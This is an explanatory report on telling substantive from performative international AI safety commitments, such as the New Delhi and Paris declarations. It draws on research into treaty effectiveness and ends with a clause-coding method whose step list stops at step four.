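# How to tell whether an international commitment on AI safety constrains behavior

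## What states have promised about AI, and what it means for a promise to bind

International commitments on AI safety are promises that governments make to one another, or that companies make to governments, about how they will develop, test, use or oversee artificial intelligence. Most concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. The first global summit on the subject met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Since then governments have regularly issued declarations, calls and understandings, and have produced a few treaties.

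It is hard to know which of these promises change behavior. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the closing text of India's AI Impact Summit. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the 88 endorsers included the United States and China, and described the agreement as non-binding and thin on operational detail. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralized oversight of AI. The United States could endorse the declaration and still reject such oversight because endorsement did not place it under any.

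Nine months later, nine states signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations, and developers promise mechanisms for shutting their models down. The New Delhi group has more than nine times as many countries, but that doesn't show whether any government or laboratory in either group has since tested, funded, published or switched off anything it otherwise wouldn't have.

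### The kinds of instrument

A treaty is a written agreement under international law. When a state's representative signs the finished text, the state usually takes on only a limited duty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty as legally binding, in many countries after a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect only once enough states have ratified it to meet the threshold in its text. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. Once a treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it are obliged to one another to carry out its terms, but states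 that have only signed it are not.

A more recent agreement of this type creates the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China proposed in 2025. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. To learn how many states it obliges, an observer has to count ratifications rather than signatures, and then check what membership requires, since a state can join an organization, pay its dues and attend its meetings without changing how it treats any AI model.

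Summit declarations are soft law, meaning written international commitments that are not legally binding. Officials negotiate a text, leaders or ministers endorse it, and the host publishes it with a list of endorsers. States do not ratify the text, and no court hears complaints of breach. No permanent body handles follow-up either. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits still rely on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

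Some texts that look like declarations are closer to appeals. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that its signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. A leader who signs such a call has stated what the world ought to do, and an assessor should not score that as a promise that the leader's own government will legislate for mandatory testing.

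Leaders may also reach an understanding without publishing a text. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged coordination on AI safety risks and human control of AI, but there is no mention of military decisions. Outsiders have no agreed wording to compare with what either military does, though such an understanding may still matter a good deal to the two leaders.

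Companies make pledges to governments too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frontier safety policies setting out how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do if they found any. At New Delhi, Nolan reported, firms endorsed further commitments to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. These pledges are not enforceable under international law, though a national regulator may act against a company whose public statements mislead. Both heads of government and chief executives signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026, and some of its paragraphs commit only the developers.

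"Binding" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. To a lawyer, a promise binds if breaking it would violate the law. To someone studying conduct, it binds if the signatory acts differently because of it, and the clearer word for that is "constrain". A legally binding treaty can fail to constrain its parties because they were already doing everything it requires. A declaration can constrain a ministry that has built its budget request around it, even if the declaration has no legal force.

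### The record since 2023

Even signatory counts need checking. The President of the Republic of Finland announced the Call for Control with 22 leaders from 20 countries (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The two numbers differ partly because Finland supplied both its president and its prime minister. A day later, Stanciuc put the total at 21 countries plus the European Commission. Each figure is correct for what it counts and when.

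It is harder to establish who signed the November declaration in Paris. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, relayed a list from the Canadian prime minister's office with six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list has nine states and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list, while the Japanese company Sakana AI and the civil society groups appear only on the Canadian one. According to the Canadian statement, the declaration remains open to new signatories, which could explain the additional states on the Dutch list but not the absence of Sakana AI. The declaration's title also varies, and the French presidency (Élysée) published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration is easy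 to confuse with the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, a separate document with a different and much longer list of signatories.

Taking part in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is not the same as signing an agreement, and it commits a state to no particular AI policy. The UN convened all 193 member states for the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a forum with a second session due in New York in May 2027.

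An announcement also does not mean that the thing announced exists. In September 2026 the United States and China said in separate statements that they had agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). In mid-November the channel had not yet been created, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dates below show when commitments were signed, endorsed or announced.

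| Date | Commitment | Kind of instrument | Who signed or took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | 28 countries and the European Union |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Summit declaration; company pledge | 10 countries and the European Union; 16 companies at launch |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty | 9 states and the European Union on the opening day; more since |
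| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Summit declaration | 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Summit declaration | 86 countries and 2 international organizations |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Forum, with no pledge to sign | 193 UN member states convened |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | Treaty (signatures, not ratifications) | 29 countries |
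| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders' appeal | 20 countries at launch; 21 and the European Commission a day later |
| September 2026 | US-China AI incident channel | Parallel government statements | 2 countries |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Declaration with company pledges | 9 states and 9 companies on the Dutch list |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Leaders' understanding, no published text | 2 countries |

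The commitments with the most participants are also the loosest. Eleven rows are too few to establish a general rule, especially since hosts invite very different numbers of participants. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a commitment is strong because many have joined it.

### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Researchers who study treaties distinguish compliance, effectiveness and depth, which everyday talk about "keeping a promise" blurs. Compliance means that a signatory does what the text requires, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is how much the commitment itself changes what signatories do. Depth is how far the commitment requires signatories to depart from what they would do without it.

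A speed limit shows the difference between complying with a rule and being affected by it. Suppose the limit on a road is 50 km/h. A cautious driver who would do 45 without the limit still does 45. She complies, but the limit has no effect on her. A fast driver who would do 90 without the limit does 60 because of it. He breaks the limit every day, yet it slows him by 30 km/h. A third driver would do 70 without the limit and slows to exactly 50, so he complies because of it.

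| Driver | Speed without the limit | Speed with the limit | Complies? | Depth | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 45 | 45 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 90 | 60 | No | 40 | 30 |
| Moderate | 70 | 50 | Yes | 20 | 20 |

Write *B* for the speed a driver would choose without the limit, *A* for the actual speed and *L* for the limit. Effectiveness is *B* − *A*. Depth is *B* − *L*, or zero for a driver who would have stayed under the limit anyway. The fast driver's depth of 40 consists of the 30 by which he slows down and a shortfall (*A* − *L*) of 10. An official who reported only the compliance rate, two drivers out of three, would count the cautious driver as a success and the fast one as a failure, even though the fast driver accounts for most of the total reduction in speed. The same official could reach perfect compliance by raising the limit to 100, but the limit would then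 slow nobody down.

To judge whether a commitment constrained a signatory, we have to estimate *B*, what the signatory would have done without it. Past conduct is an unreliable substitute for *B* because other conditions may have changed. Suppose a driver did 70 km/h last week and does 45 today, after a speed limit sign went up, but the road is now icy. If we only compared the two speeds, we would wrongly attribute the drop of 25 km/h to the sign when the ice caused it. In AI policy, governments and developers may become more cautious in the same months for other reasons, such as an alarming incident, pressure from customers, or a domestic bill that was already in draft. Nobody can observe *B* directly, so any verdict on effectiveness is an inference, and a careful assessor will say how confident they are in it.

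The same reasoning applies to the Paris Declaration's promise of shutdown mechanisms. A developer that could already halt its models, and fully intended to keep that ability, is like the cautious driver. It complies from the first day, but the promise has not changed its behavior. By contrast, a government with no testing staff might promise an agency of 100 people and hire only 40, none of whom it would have hired otherwise. It would have broken its promise, but it would still have 40 more testers because of it. Real commitments are harder to score than either case because they can rarely be measured on one scale and drafters often leave *L* vague.

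A commitment is substantive if it makes its signatories act differently, in the promised direction, from how they would have acted without it, and performative if it doesn't change what they do. The same text can be substantive for some signatories and performative for others, so it usually makes sense to assess one signatory and one promise at a time.

### Sincerity, fulfilment and difference

Commentary on AI diplomacy often conflates three questions: whether the signatory was sincere, whether it did what it promised, and whether the promise changed its behavior. Each needs its own evidence. Sincerity concerns intentions, which outsiders can seldom see. To judge whether a state kept its promise, an assessor has to compare its conduct with the text. To judge whether the promise changed that conduct, the assessor has to estimate what the state would have done without it, perhaps by looking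 at similar states that did not sign or at plans that predate the signature.

A government may sincerely promise to test AI models and keep that promise without changing anything it does, because it already funds a laboratory to test them. A promise can also constrain a government whose leader signed it only for publicity, if civil servants write the pledge into a work plan and a later minister finds it awkward to cancel.

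Public criticism of these texts also tends to bundle these questions together. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris text lacks teeth, which is a complaint about enforcement. Penalties affect whether signatories will feel pressure to perform, but a promise can change conduct without them, and even heavy penalties will not change conduct if the promise demands little. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the official New Delhi outcome left out risks that delegates had discussed urgently in the corridors, including loss of control. That is a complaint about depth, in the sense used above, because the text required no change in behavior on those risks.

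In this report, a commitment is "performative" if it does not change a state's behavior. The word is an insult in ordinary speech, but here it implies nothing about honesty. States often commit, without deceit, to what they already do, either because negotiators settle on wording that everyone can accept or because a government wants credit for an existing policy.

Such a pledge can still show other governments where agreement exists and give later negotiators something to build on. The November 2026 Paris text, for example, lists the Seoul company commitments and the Call for Control among the efforts that prepared the ground for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar case for the voluntary New Delhi commitments, telling Nolan that the existence of any commitments was a good sign and that they might begin a process leading to binding agreements. That possibility does not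 make the present commitments binding. A performative pledge can also do harm, because a public that mistakes it for a substantive one may stop asking for more.

The classification can also change over time. A promise to keep testing models before release is performative as long as the government that signed it would test them anyway. If a later government would rather stop, but continues because abandoning a public commitment would embarrass it, the promise has become substantive with the same wording. The two situations look the same from outside because testing continues in both. A verdict on a commitment therefore needs a date, and an assessor who sees no change in conduct has to ask what would have happened without the promise before calling it performative.

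## How far ratified treaties have changed behavior

A ratified treaty is the most formal promise a state can make to other states, and researchers have studied the effects of some treaties for decades. Their results give an assessor a starting expectation for an AI agreement. The largest body of work concerns human rights, where scholars have debated for more than twenty years whether ratification makes governments treat people better. On that evidence, ratification alone usually changes little, but it seems to have mattered in some circumstances, which are worth looking for in an AI commitment.

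### Comparing states that ratified with states that did not

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway assembled yearly records on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. In all but the last of these areas, the treaties govern only what the state and its agents do. Hathaway chose those areas partly because a government can usually control its police and judges more easily than private citizens, which makes lack of capacity a weaker excuse for failing to comply.

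Countries' actual practice was hard to measure. For torture, researchers working with Hathaway read the US State Department's annual human-rights reports and scored each country from 1 to 5 according to the wording. "Occasional" torture scored 3, "common" torture 4 and "widespread" torture 5. A second researcher rescored a fifth of the sample, and the two sets of scores agreed well. The team used the same reports to score trials on ten elements, such as the right to counsel and the right to appeal. Hathaway took death tolls from a University of Maryland research center, civil liberties ratings from Freedom House, and the share of men in each parliament from the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

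With these scores Hathaway could compare ratifiers with non-ratifiers. On every measure below, a lower number means better practice.

| Treaty | Practice measured | Ratifiers' average | Non-ratifiers' average | Ratifiers compared with what Hathaway's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide, 0 to 5 | 0.074 | 0.093 | Worse |
| Torture Convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 | No clear difference |
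| Torture Convention, Article 21 | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.06 | 2.85 | No clear difference |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Unfair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 | No clear difference |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Limits on civil liberty, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 | No clear difference |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men in parliament | 91% | 93% | No clear difference |
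| American Torture Convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 2.96 | Worse |

Countries that ratified the worldwide treaties had better average records than those that didn't, though often by very little. For several regional treaties, including the American Torture Convention shown here, ratifiers had worse averages. Ratification was also common among some of the worst offenders. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had joined the Genocide Convention, compared with 47% of those where killings ran at 64,000 to 128,000 a year.

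Averages like these help assess compliance. To study effectiveness, Hathaway estimated *B*, each country's conduct without the treaty. She built a statistical model that predicted a country's score from factors including its wealth, level of democracy, population, wars, dependence on aid and score the year before, and she gave each country its own baseline. Then she checked whether countries that had ratified did better or worse than the model predicted. The last column shows the results.

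The raw averages and the adjusted comparison differ most for Article 21, an optional clause of the Torture Convention that lets other states file complaints. States that accepted it tortured much less than the rest, and on averages alone it would look like the most successful human-rights provision on torture in the data. But once Hathaway accounted for their other characteristics, these states did no better than she would have expected without the clause. It seems to have attracted states that already behaved well.

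Hathaway found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practice across all countries. Full democracies that ratified scored better than expected on genocide, on civil liberties (under an optional protocol to the Covenant) and on women in parliament, but worse than expected on torture. Most of the better results disappeared when she also included less complete democracies.

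The "worse" entries in the table do not show that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may have been more inclined to ratify, for reasons the model did not capture, and Hathaway said she could not rule this out. The Genocide Convention result also lost statistical significance without the individual country baselines. Her more dependable finding is that improvement was rare across the many places she looked for it.

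Hathaway's comparison may also have missed some improvement because, as she acknowledged, human-rights treaties might have raised standards among non-ratifiers as well as ratifiers. Similarly, if a new speed limit on one road slowed drivers just as much on neighboring roads, comparing the roads would show no difference even though the limit had worked.

### Credit without change

In Hathaway's explanation, ratifying a treaty binds a state in law and also expresses a position, much as a legislator's vote for a popular resolution does. When other states can see and punish violations, as with a trade agreement, a government has little to gain from joining unless it means to comply. When monitoring and enforcement are weak, a government can get credit for its position without changing its conduct. Ratification may even make matters worse by reducing the pressure for real reform.

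Human-rights treaties fit that description well. They protect a state's own inhabitants, so a violation rarely injures another government. Other governments also can't retaliate in kind, since threatening to mistreat their own citizens would deter nobody. Most of the treaties rely on states to report on themselves, and Hathaway noted that many states repeatedly failed to do even that, without consequence.

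A government can ratify a treaty in good faith and still fail to comply. Its foreign ministry may find that it cannot change what happens in police stations, or one branch of government may refuse to carry out a treaty that another joined. Ratifying earns a government credit only because some ratifiers do comply and outsiders can't easily tell which ones.

Sociologists who study organizations call it decoupling when an organization adopts a policy on paper but doesn't change its practice. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, applied the idea to governments. One of their examples is Guatemala, which ratified its first worldwide human-rights treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six of the main ones by 1992, yet violations there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

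To see whether Guatemala was typical, they followed 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state on a five-level scale of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, and counted how many of the six treaties it had ratified. After accounting for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression, they found that states that had ratified more treaties were somewhat more repressive. They called this "radical decoupling", meaning that practice moved in the opposite direction from policy. They added that governments might have been using the treaties as cover for repression, or might already have been growing more violent while the treaties did nothing to stop them.

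The estimated negative effect of ratification is fragile. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for year-to-year changes common to all countries, the estimate shrank by half and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. An assessor can therefore rely on their finding of no improvement, but the apparent harm is unproven.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's other main finding is that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organizations repressed less, which held in every version of the model. They interpret this to mean that governments make promises they don't intend to keep, the promises help turn human rights into a standard that nobody can openly reject, and activists then use the standard against those same governments. They titled the article for this "paradox of empty promises".

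The statistics support only part of that story. The model measured ratification and links to outside organizations separately, so it did not test whether the links helped more in states that had ratified. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expected the pressure to work whether or not a government had ratified. The idea that activists get their leverage from the promise itself rests more on case histories.

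### Citizens who can use a treaty

Beth Simmons took up that idea in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She agreed with the skeptics that foreign governments have little interest in enforcing these treaties, and looked instead at people inside the country. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) restates her argument that citizens will organize around a treaty when they have both something to gain and some chance of success. Citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights in question, while those of a stable autocracy have a great deal to gain but almost no chance of success. Treaties should therefore matter most in between, in countries whose political future is unsettled.

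*Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) reports that Simmons examined thirteen agreements and found that practice improved after seven of them, largely in countries in transition between autocracy and democracy. She also used case studies to trace how this happened, including campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia. In Colombia, the treaty affected practice through constitutional law on access to reproductive health care.

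Later work examined some of the steps between ratification and changed behavior. Simmons cites research by Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink that found more human-rights litigation in the courts of countries with specific treaty commitments. She also found, with Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, that countries that ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later wrote constitutions closer to its contents.

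Simmons also tested public opinion. Between 2005 and 2011 she asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse in interrogations even at some cost to intelligence gathering. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that their country had ratified a treaty against such abuse. Among those who read this, 67% answered yes in the United States, compared with 56% of those who didn't. In Colombia the figures were 50% and 37%. Because of the random assignment, these differences are good evidence that reading about the treaty changed people's answers. But the respondents were students, faculty and people at academic conferences, and a change in survey answers doesn't show that interrogators changed their behavior.

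Simmons also reports a result that fits poorly with Hathaway's explanation that governments ratify to gain credit. Simmons and Richard Nielsen found practically no increase in foreign investment, trade or aid after ratification. They found no public recognition for ratifiers in 3,625 daily press briefings by the US State Department, and only faint traces of it in European Union briefings. Amnesty International did not treat ratifiers more leniently either. Governments may still have hoped for rewards that never came, or wanted to please an audience at home, but the simple version of the explanation, in which foreign powers reward ratification, looks weak.

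Simmons estimates the effect of ratification separately for different groups of countries, rather than once for all ratifiers. The average effect can be close to zero even when ratification changes behavior in some countries and not in others. An assessor should therefore ask who inside a signatory state would benefit if it kept its promise, and whether they can use courts, elections or a free press to demand that it does.

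### Stricter monitors and older trends

Another reply is that the measure has changed. Most of these studies use scores taken from annual reports, and Christopher Fariss argued that the people who write those reports have become stricter. They have better information than they had in the 1970s and 1980s, and they count more kinds of treatment as abuse.

Suppose that a country's police tortured 1,000 prisoners in 1985 and 600 in 2005. In 1985 monitors heard of 100 cases and called torture "occasional". By 2005 local groups were reporting a much larger share of cases, so monitors heard of 400 and called torture "common". The country's score on Hathaway's scale would worsen from 3 to 4 even though torture had fallen by 40%. If the country had ratified the Torture Convention in 1995, a researcher could easily blame the treaty for the worse score.

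Both earlier studies had checked for something similar. Hathaway thought the State Department was more lenient in its reports on countries that had just ratified, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found no general increase in the space the reports gave to torture in the three years after ratification. Those checks would detect a change in reporting around the date of ratification, but not a slow, worldwide tightening of standards over decades.

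Fariss tried to correct for that drift. As Chilton and Posner describe the method, he combined thirteen measures, including records of events such as genocides and political executions, which depend less on the standards of the year a report was written. He used these records to estimate how far the more subjective scores had shifted. The corrected scores showed human rights improving over time, and in 2018 he reported that countries that had ratified the main treaties generally had better human rights records. Other scholars dispute how he built the model and how far he extrapolated from limited data. Even so, his work removes much of the reason for thinking that ratification makes governments behave worse, and it moves the estimated effect up to around zero or somewhat above.

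Chilton and Posner then questioned whether the improvement had anything to do with treaties. Countries almost never withdraw from treaties they have ratified, so ratification becomes more common over time. Respect for human rights has also risen on Fariss's scores, so the two would be correlated whether or not one caused the other. On a graph of worldwide repression, the improvement seems to begin in the 1970s, before states started to ratify the Torture Convention in the 1980s. A country's score in 1980 also predicts its score in 2000 well, which suggests that the causes were older and slower.

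They ran a placebo test to see how misleading such trends could be. They repeatedly assigned imaginary ratifications to countries at random and estimated their "effect" on real human-rights scores. The positive effects they had first found for real ratifications fell within the range that the random ones produced. They also noted that the corrected scores, which measure repression, appear to improve after a country ratifies a treaty on women's rights or on economic and cultural rights. Treaties on those subjects have no obvious way to reduce torture, so the pattern looks more like a shared trend than an effect of ratification.

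This moves the estimate back toward zero and makes it more uncertain, but it does not prove that treaties have no effect. Chilton and Posner used a deliberately simple model with three control variables and did not test Simmons's main claim, that treaties work under particular conditions. Their warning still applies to that claim, because countries in transition are changing quickly for many reasons, which makes it especially hard to separate the effect of a treaty from that of a new constitution or the fall of a dictator.

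### Treaties outside human rights

Human rights might be harder for treaties to influence than other areas. A 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* combined studies of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, told the science magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to include in the statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

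In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, team members Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently produced the effects their drafters intended. In the other five areas, the team found no measurable effect on average. A separate review, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, supports the finding on trade. It gathers 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor. The estimates vary widely, but on average they show that membership increased trade.

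Poirier and Hoffman report that, among treaties outside trade and finance, the one design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to do worse, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it. The studies found larger effects around the time of signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may influence governments. Another possibility is that governments sign when they are already changing their behavior.

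A synthesis like this is useful mainly because it makes people less tempted to argue from a favorite case. The team also registered and published its plan in advance. The plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists comparisons by policy area and enforcement mechanism, so the researchers are less likely to have chosen these factors only after seeing the results.

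Combining studies doesn't correct their flaws. If many of them attribute a worldwide trend to a treaty, or use scores that became stricter over time, the combined result will be more precise but have the same bias. Averages also hide exceptions. The 53 treaties are a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 in existence, and presumably the ones for which somebody had collected data.

To compare studies of child labor with studies of trade flows, Hoffman's team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). A 2% fall in some harmful practice with a standard error of 0.5 would have a Z of 4, while a 20% fall with a standard error of 10 would have a Z of only 2. A high Z shows that an effect is easy to tell apart from chance, not that behavior changed much. Trade treaties may therefore score higher partly because customs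 offices count goods more accurately than anyone counts acts of torture.

The finding on enforcement may not be causal, because penalties were not assigned to treaties at random. States may accept penalties mostly where they already intend to comply, so an enforcement clause may indicate that a treaty will work without being the reason it does. Hathaway's result for Article 21 shows how that can happen. Still, the finding agrees with her account of why trade differs from human rights, and an assessor can check a treaty's text for an enforcement clause.

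The null result for oversight and transparency clauses is a weaker reason to ignore them than it appears. Hathaway's explanation gives monitoring a central role, but it refers to monitoring that actually takes place, and many states ignored the reporting duties they had accepted. A clause that requires reports may achieve nothing if nobody reads them or responds when one is missing.

### When ratification has mattered

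Treaties have changed behavior most consistently in trade and finance. A country that breaks a trade agreement injures identifiable foreign exporters, whose governments can find out and retaliate. For other treaties, the best evidence comes from countries where people could invoke the treaty at home, such as Simmons's transitional states. Chilton and Posner also cite work by Jana von Stein, who found less prohibited child labor in democracies that had ratified the Minimum Age Convention, which sets a minimum age for employment.

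The state also has to be able to carry out what it ratified. Chilton and Posner also cite Wade Cole, who found that ratification was associated with better protection of rights where the bureaucracy was more capable, and Yonatan Lupu, who found the same where more actors in the legislature could block the government. Most of these findings come from one or a few studies each, and they are open to the objection about trends. They are more useful for judging where an effect is plausible than for estimating how large it will be.

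If a newly ratified treaty has no penalties, no injured party able to respond and no organized group at home to take it up, an assessor should presume that conduct will stay about the same until there is specific evidence otherwise. Each of the three that a treaty does have is a reason to relax this presumption.

### Carrying the results over to AI

Foreign governments have a reason to care whether a state complies with an AI treaty, which they lack for human rights treaties. If one state let its laboratories skip required safety tests, its rivals might fear both an accident and the lead that state could gain. They would have reason to watch for violations, and they could respond by dropping their own restraint. In that respect, an AI treaty might work more like a trade agreement. But rivalry also makes cheating more tempting, because a state that honors a burdensome limit may fall behind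 one that doesn't. Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable average effect for security treaties, where states are also rivals, so rivalry alone is clearly not enough to make a treaty effective.

Private companies do most of the work that an AI safety treaty would regulate. Hathaway deliberately concentrated on conduct by the state's own agents and still found little improvement, and a duty to change what private actors do is normally harder to carry out. But there are few frontier developers, and a capable government could inspect them more easily than it could supervise every police station in the country. It may not want to, though, when it sees those companies as a national asset.

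Statistics are also less useful for judging AI treaties because few countries have a company that trains frontier models. Hathaway could average over 166 countries because every country has police and courts. If fifty states ratified a treaty on training frontier models but the United States and China stayed out, most frontier development would go on as before despite the impressive ratification count. An assessor has to look at the few states whose violations would matter, and an average from human-rights research is weak evidence about any one of them.

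Simmons's conditions apply only partly to AI. The United States is closer to her stable democracies, and China to her stable autocracies, than either is to the countries in transition where she found most of the effects. She expected treaties to do little in stable democracies because citizens there already have the rights in question. That reasoning does not carry over to AI, because people in a democracy may have no legal protection against an unsafe model and so may have good reason to use a treaty if their courts will hear them.

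*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* distinguishes whether tobacco-control policies work from whether adopting a treaty about them does. Earlier researchers had shown that many of the policies reduce smoking when governments carry them out in full, but not that the treaty led governments to carry out policies they would otherwise have neglected. These two questions are also easy to confuse with AI, where a treaty would likewise be aimed at an industry. Proof that safety testing catches dangerous models would not show that an agreement on testing led to any testing.

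AI development also moves faster than human rights practice. Hathaway counted the years since ratification because she expected any effect to build up slowly, and the campaigns and court cases Simmons studied also took years. AI developers release new models every few months. A treaty that took a decade to change conduct could count as a success in human rights, but in AI it would come too late for many generations of models.

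## Reading the text for duties that can be checked

The text of a commitment is usually public within a day or two of signing, though its effects can take years to appear. An assessor can therefore use the text to work out *L*, what the signatories promised to do, before looking at what they did. Diplomatic texts mix firm promises, loose intentions and statements of belief, often in the same paragraph. Assessors usually separate these by coding the text, which means dividing it into small pieces and answering the same written questions about each one. People who disagree about whether a declaration constrains its signatories can then find the exact clauses they read differently.

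### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret, apply or carry out the rule. An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another.

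| Dimension | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Unconditional duty, with clear intent to be legally bound | Duties with conditions or escape clauses | Recommendations, or an explicit statement that the text is not binding |
| Precision | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain | Broad areas of discretion | Nobody could determine whether conduct complies |
| Delegation | Courts or agencies make binding decisions | Non-binding arbitration, or monitoring and publicity | Political bargaining, or a forum for negotiations |

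The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is binding and highly precise, and it delegates substantial authority. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding and delegated little authority, but it was moderately precise.

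Negotiators can also weaken a duty inside a binding treaty. The UN climate convention requires its parties to act on greenhouse gases but lets them take their own priorities and circumstances into account. Under the International Monetary Fund's articles, members agree to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

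Vague wording is a bigger problem between states than within them. The main US antitrust law forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them, and this works because courts have spent more than a century deciding which agreements it covers. Few international texts have a court to interpret them, so a state that makes a vague promise usually also decides what it means. Abbott and colleagues add that vagueness is generally a deliberate political choice, not a drafting failure.

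### Eight questions for each clause

These scales suit treaties better than summit declarations, because almost every clause in a declaration would score near the bottom. An assessor can tell such clauses apart by breaking the three dimensions into eight yes-or-no questions.

| Dimension | Question | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Does the clause commit anyone to act? | A verb such as "commit", "agree" or "will" |
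| Obligation | Does it leave a way out? | Wording that lets a signatory narrow or avoid the duty by its own judgment |
| Precision | Does it name a responsible actor? | The duty falls on one identified group of signatories |
| Precision | Does it name a measurable result? | A product or act that either exists or doesn't |
| Precision | Does it set a deadline? | A date, or an event that starts a clock |
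| Delegation | Can a third party judge performance? | Someone other than the party with the duty has authority to say whether it was met |
| Delegation | Is there a review? | A scheduled report or meeting on progress |
| Delegation | Is there a consequence? | A stated response to failure |

Yes-or-no answers lose detail, but people can give them more consistently. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, began with finer scales for some features of 211 global environmental treaties. Many of the categories contained few treaties or none, and the coding became much less reliable, so they mostly recorded only whether each feature was present.

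The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one official version of the text and keep a copy.
2. Split it into single promises, each with one main action. "We will publish our results and create a database" is two promises.
3. Set aside statements of value, descriptions and clauses that only recognize or note something, but count the last group.
4. Answer the remaining questions for each promise, using rules written down beforehand.
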